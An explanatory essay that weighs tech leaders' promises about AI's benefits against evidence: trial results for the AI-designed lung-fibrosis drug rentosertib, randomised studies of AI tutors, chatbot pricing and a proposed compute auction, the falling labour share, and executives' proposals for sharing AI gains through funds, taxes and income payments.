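Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company listed in Hong Kong, used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. AJMC, a health-care news site, reported that 30 months passed between the start of the search for a protein to target and the end of the first safety tests.

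The next trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. It measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest single dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. These groups are so small that if one treated patient's result had differed by 500 millilitres, the treated group's average would have moved by 28 millilitres, nearly a quarter of the gap between the two groups.

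The Phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico treated the first patient in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Across the industry, about half of the drugs that enter Phase 3 are approved. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, was careful when he spoke to reporters, saying that the drug would be the first of its kind "if we outperform the standard of care" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

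Amodei allowed for this kind of delay in *Machines of Loving Grace*. AI can shorten the search for a molecule, but testing the effects of a year of treatment still takes a year.

Who benefits from a discovery also depends on who owns it. In his August letter for Meta, Zuckerberg mentions open-source models of cells and proteins from Biohub, the research organisation he founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan. Any laboratory can use these models now, but patients will benefit only after someone turns a finding into a treatment and tests it. He also mentions new crystal structures that Meta's researchers have generated for augmented-reality glasses. These will mainly benefit Meta and the people who buy its glasses.

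### A tutor for everyone

Zuckerberg promises everyone a tutor "with a PhD in every subject and unlimited patience", and says that pupils will get help that only some parents can afford today. Researchers have tested AI tutors in randomised trials, with mixed results.

They report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores spread. The last column of the table shows where each effect would place a student who would otherwise have finished in the middle, at the 50th percentile.

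| Trial | Students | Use of AI | Effect, standard deviations | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | 1,763 in junior secondary schools | Google's Gemini in about half of maths lessons, led by teachers | +0.26 | 60th |
| Tennessee, two years | Low scorers in 18 middle schools | Khan Academy maths practice with an AI tutor | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | 52nd or 53rd |
| One US university | Course sections taught by 30 instructors | Access to an AI tutor built into the course | −0.37 | 36th |
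| 19 universities, three semesters | 7,200, mostly in applied science and maths | Tools that each instructor designed | +0.32 | 63rd |

Google tested its own product in Sierra Leone. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that pupils there typically progress by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. American middle-school pupils gain about 0.3 a year in maths, so the same improvement, about 0.25, would be less than a year's progress for them.

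Google's technical report also gives a larger effect, 0.38, for pupils who used Gemini for at least 12 hours (LearnLM Team and Fab AI (2026), in *Teaching with Gemini*). That is close to the overall effect divided by the share of pupils who reached 12 hours, 69 per cent. This calculation assumes that pupils who used Gemini for less time, even 11 hours, learned nothing extra, so 0.38 is probably too high.

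The trial compared 24 classes that used Gemini with 24 that did not, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economics experiments. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from computers, new lesson plans or teacher training. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran the Tennessee trial, reported in *One Click Away*. Pupils practised on Khan Academy, a free learning site, during their usual remedial maths sessions, and could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. They improved about as much as pupils who used Khan Academy without AI in other studies. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days. Pupils asked it for help in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they got something wrong, and their messages were mostly bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

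Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, had already told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students. He stresses a higher figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*: 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. This is a fair measure of what Khan Academy can do for pupils who use it, but it covers the whole site, not only the AI.

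Other schools have had the same trouble. In a Stanford study that LA School Report describes, pupils were supposed to use an AI tutor for an hour a week, but those in one district used it for about two minutes and those in another for about five. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, those with AI support attempted fewer questions but were more accurate on the ones they reached.

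The two university trials had opposite results. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of course-integrated AI tutoring on student performance and engagement*, found that students with access to a tutor got lower final grades than students in other sections of the same course. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes. The instructors made coaching agents that asked questions before giving answers, simulations of business meetings, and tools for practising before exams. The researchers then compared the change in exam scores since earlier years between classes that got the tools at once and classes that had to wait a term.

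Li and colleagues think their result was better because instructors know their own students. The result may also reflect that the instructors were volunteers with regular technical help. The plausible range for the gain is 0.06 to 0.59, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked. The researchers counted only supervised exams in which students could not use AI. They had not registered that rule in advance, but it makes the result more believable because a chatbot can easily raise the marks of students who have learned nothing.

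These results support a narrower promise than Zuckerberg's. AI can help students when a teacher builds it into the course, but access alone did little for the struggling pupils in Tennessee. A free tutor could widen the gap that Zuckerberg expects it to close if keen pupils use it and others ignore it.

### Free versions and the auction for the rest

Free chatbots have spread fast. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and most paid nothing. The companies still have to recover the cost of providing them, and in early 2026 OpenAI began showing adverts to some American users. Subscribers get higher usage limits on better models. OpenAI's most expensive personal plan cost $200 a month when introduced in 2024, or $2,400 a year, which is more than twice the average annual income per person in Sierra Leone.

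Companies also keep some of their strongest models from the public because criminals might misuse them. Zuckerberg argues that such limits concentrate power, and that society is safer if everyone has good tools and defenders have more computing power than attackers. If he is right, the limits mostly protect the position of the organisations allowed to use the models, but if he is wrong about safety, they protect people who would never have used them.

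For people who want more than the free version, Meta plans a "dynamic auction" for computing power. Zuckerberg says it will guarantee "the lowest price possible" and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. He does not explain the rules, but in one common kind of auction every winner pays the lowest successful bid.

Suppose Meta has 100 hours of computing to sell. A bank will pay up to $50 an hour for 60 hours, a start-up up to $20 for 30 hours, and a school up to $5 for 40 hours. The bank and the start-up get all they want, the school gets the last 10 hours, and everyone pays $5 an hour. If the bank then decides it needs 80 hours, the start-up gets the remaining 20, the price rises to $20 and the school gets nothing.

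So the "lowest price" is the lowest at which demand doesn't exceed supply, and it can be far above what the computing costs Meta. "Most valuable" means what people will pay most for. A bank can outbid a school because it has more money, even if the school's project would do more good.

The auction has advantages over a fixed price. At night, when few businesses are bidding, the school might get its hours for almost nothing, using chips that would otherwise sit idle. But Meta would decide how many chips to auction and how many to keep for its own advertising systems, and outsiders would need to know those numbers to judge whether the price was as low as possible.

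### How the gains could reach people

People can share in the gains from AI through lower prices, higher wages, shares in the companies or taxes that governments spend on them.

There is good evidence that people benefit from cheap or free AI products. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in *The Wall Street Journal* that generative AI had given Americans about $97 billion of value in 2024 beyond what they paid. They asked people how much money they would need to give up the tools for a month, then multiplied the average answer, $98, by about 82 million users and twelve months. The leading companies' American revenue from these tools was about $7 billion. Answers to such questions are rough, but even if people overstated the value fivefold, users would have gained more than the companies took in.

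Economists judge whether wages are keeping up by the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers instead of owners:

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (price of output × output per hour)

Workers' share of output falls when pay rises more slowly than prices and productivity combined. In American businesses outside farming, that share was above 60 per cent for most of the second half of the twentieth century. By the third quarter of 2025 it was 53.8 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947.

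The labour share has probably fallen further since, with hourly pay rising by 3 per cent a year, consumer prices by 3.7 per cent and output per hour by 2.4 per cent. Together these changes would cut it from 53.8 to roughly 52 per cent. The fall is probably smaller if the prices businesses charge for their own output rose more slowly than consumer prices.

Most of the long decline in the labour share came before generative AI, so AI can't be its main cause. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, offshoring and the growth of very large firms that need few workers for each dollar of sales. *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) found that each doubling of a region's AI patents went with a fall in the labour share of 0.5 to 1.6 per cent. But the patents predate ChatGPT, and regions that invent AI are not necessarily those that use it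 most.

Shares would spread the gains very unevenly. According to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, and the poorer half own about 1 per cent. If AI added $1 trillion to the value of those shares, the richest tenth would gain about $65,000 per household and the poorer half about $150. Pension funds spread ownership a little more widely, but a laid-off clerk with no savings would gain nothing.

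### What the executives propose

*Here's How Tech Leaders Envision The World After AI Wipes Out Millions* (Hill, 2026) describes technology leaders, economists and lawmakers looking for ways to offset lost jobs and concentrated wealth. Taxes could be one way. Some of the leaders' proposals would cost their companies a lot, and others would cost them nothing.

**Altman** made the most detailed proposal in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". Each year, large companies would give an American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. Every adult would receive a yearly payment in cash and shares, which he estimated at $13,500 after ten years. He assumed that American companies would by then be worth at least $100 trillion, so they would contribute $2.5 trillion a year, or $10,000 for each of 250 million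 adults. The land tax would provide the rest.

If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, as press estimates in 2026 suggested, it would hand over shares worth $25 billion a year. After ten years its original owners would hold about 78 per cent of their original stake. The company would not need any cash, which answers the usual objection that such taxes would force young firms to sell assets. But payments would shrink whenever share prices fell, perhaps just as people were losing their jobs.

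Altman helped to fund a trial in which 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. The recipients spent more on basic needs and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. The result suggests that most people do not stop working when they get such payments, but the trial did not test how they would manage if their jobs disappeared.

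More recently Altman has wondered about "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away. OpenAI could then supply the computing power as well as sponsor the plan. In April 2026 the company also published policy ideas that included a public wealth fund and a shift of taxes from labour towards capital, though it presented them as a starting point for discussion.

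From 2019, OpenAI's own sharing rule let its first outside investors receive at most 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that cap going to its non-profit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap in its October 2025 restructuring and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent. The non-profit benefits from this stake at any level of success, whereas it would have benefited from the cap only if OpenAI became extremely valuable. Altman forecasts that kind of success, and if he is right, the cap would have given the public much more.

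**Amodei** told Axios in 2025 that governments might take 3 per cent of an AI company's revenue each time a customer used its model, and admitted that this was not in his economic interest. On Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, that would be about $510 million a quarter. Shared among some 270 million American adults, it comes to less than $8 each a year. At the same rate, raising $1,000 a year for each adult would take about $9 trillion in annual AI revenue.

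The long-term income support that he proposed in June 2026 could cost AI companies far more, but in its policy paper Anthropic supports the strongest measures only if unemployment is high. Critics can fairly object that by then the companies will be richer and harder to tax. Anthropic's defenders can reply that taxing companies for a problem that has not yet appeared would slow down useful products, and that few companies publish any such conditions.

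Musk told a technology conference in Paris in 2024 that AI would make work optional and bring a "universal high income". He did not say who would pay for it. Even $12,000 a year for each American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion, more than 60 per cent of what the federal government now collects. Musk expects machines to make goods so plentiful that money will hardly matter. Until then, his plan would need a very large tax. In 2025, however, he led a campaign to cut federal spending.

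**Jeff Bezos**, Amazon's founder, has argued that the lower-earning half of Americans should pay no federal income tax. That group pays about 3 per cent of the total, or roughly $800 a year for each taxpayer, so the change would cost the government little and be welcome, but it would be small compared with a lost salary. Amazon would pay nothing directly and might sell a little more. Income tax also misses most of a founder's own gains, because it does not apply to a rise in the value of shares until the owner sells them. The news organisation ProPublica calculated from leaked records that Bezos's wealth grew by $99 billion between 2014 and 2018, while he paid $973 million in federal income tax.

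Existing American tax law favours equipment over workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated that the effective tax rate in the 2010s was more than 25 per cent on labour but only about 10 per cent on equipment and software. In 2025 Congress again let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, which makes servers cheaper. Firms can also deduct wages, but they pay payroll tax on them. Acemoglu argues that correcting this imbalance should come before creating new payments, because it would give employers less reason to automate. Others fear that taxing equipment more heavily would slow the investment that raises wages in the long run.

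The industry's best-known political spending has focused on how strictly to regulate AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group that opened in 2025 with more than $100 million and wants lighter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a rival group that wants stronger safeguards. Neither group was set up to campaign for a wealth fund, a tax on AI revenue or a guaranteed income.
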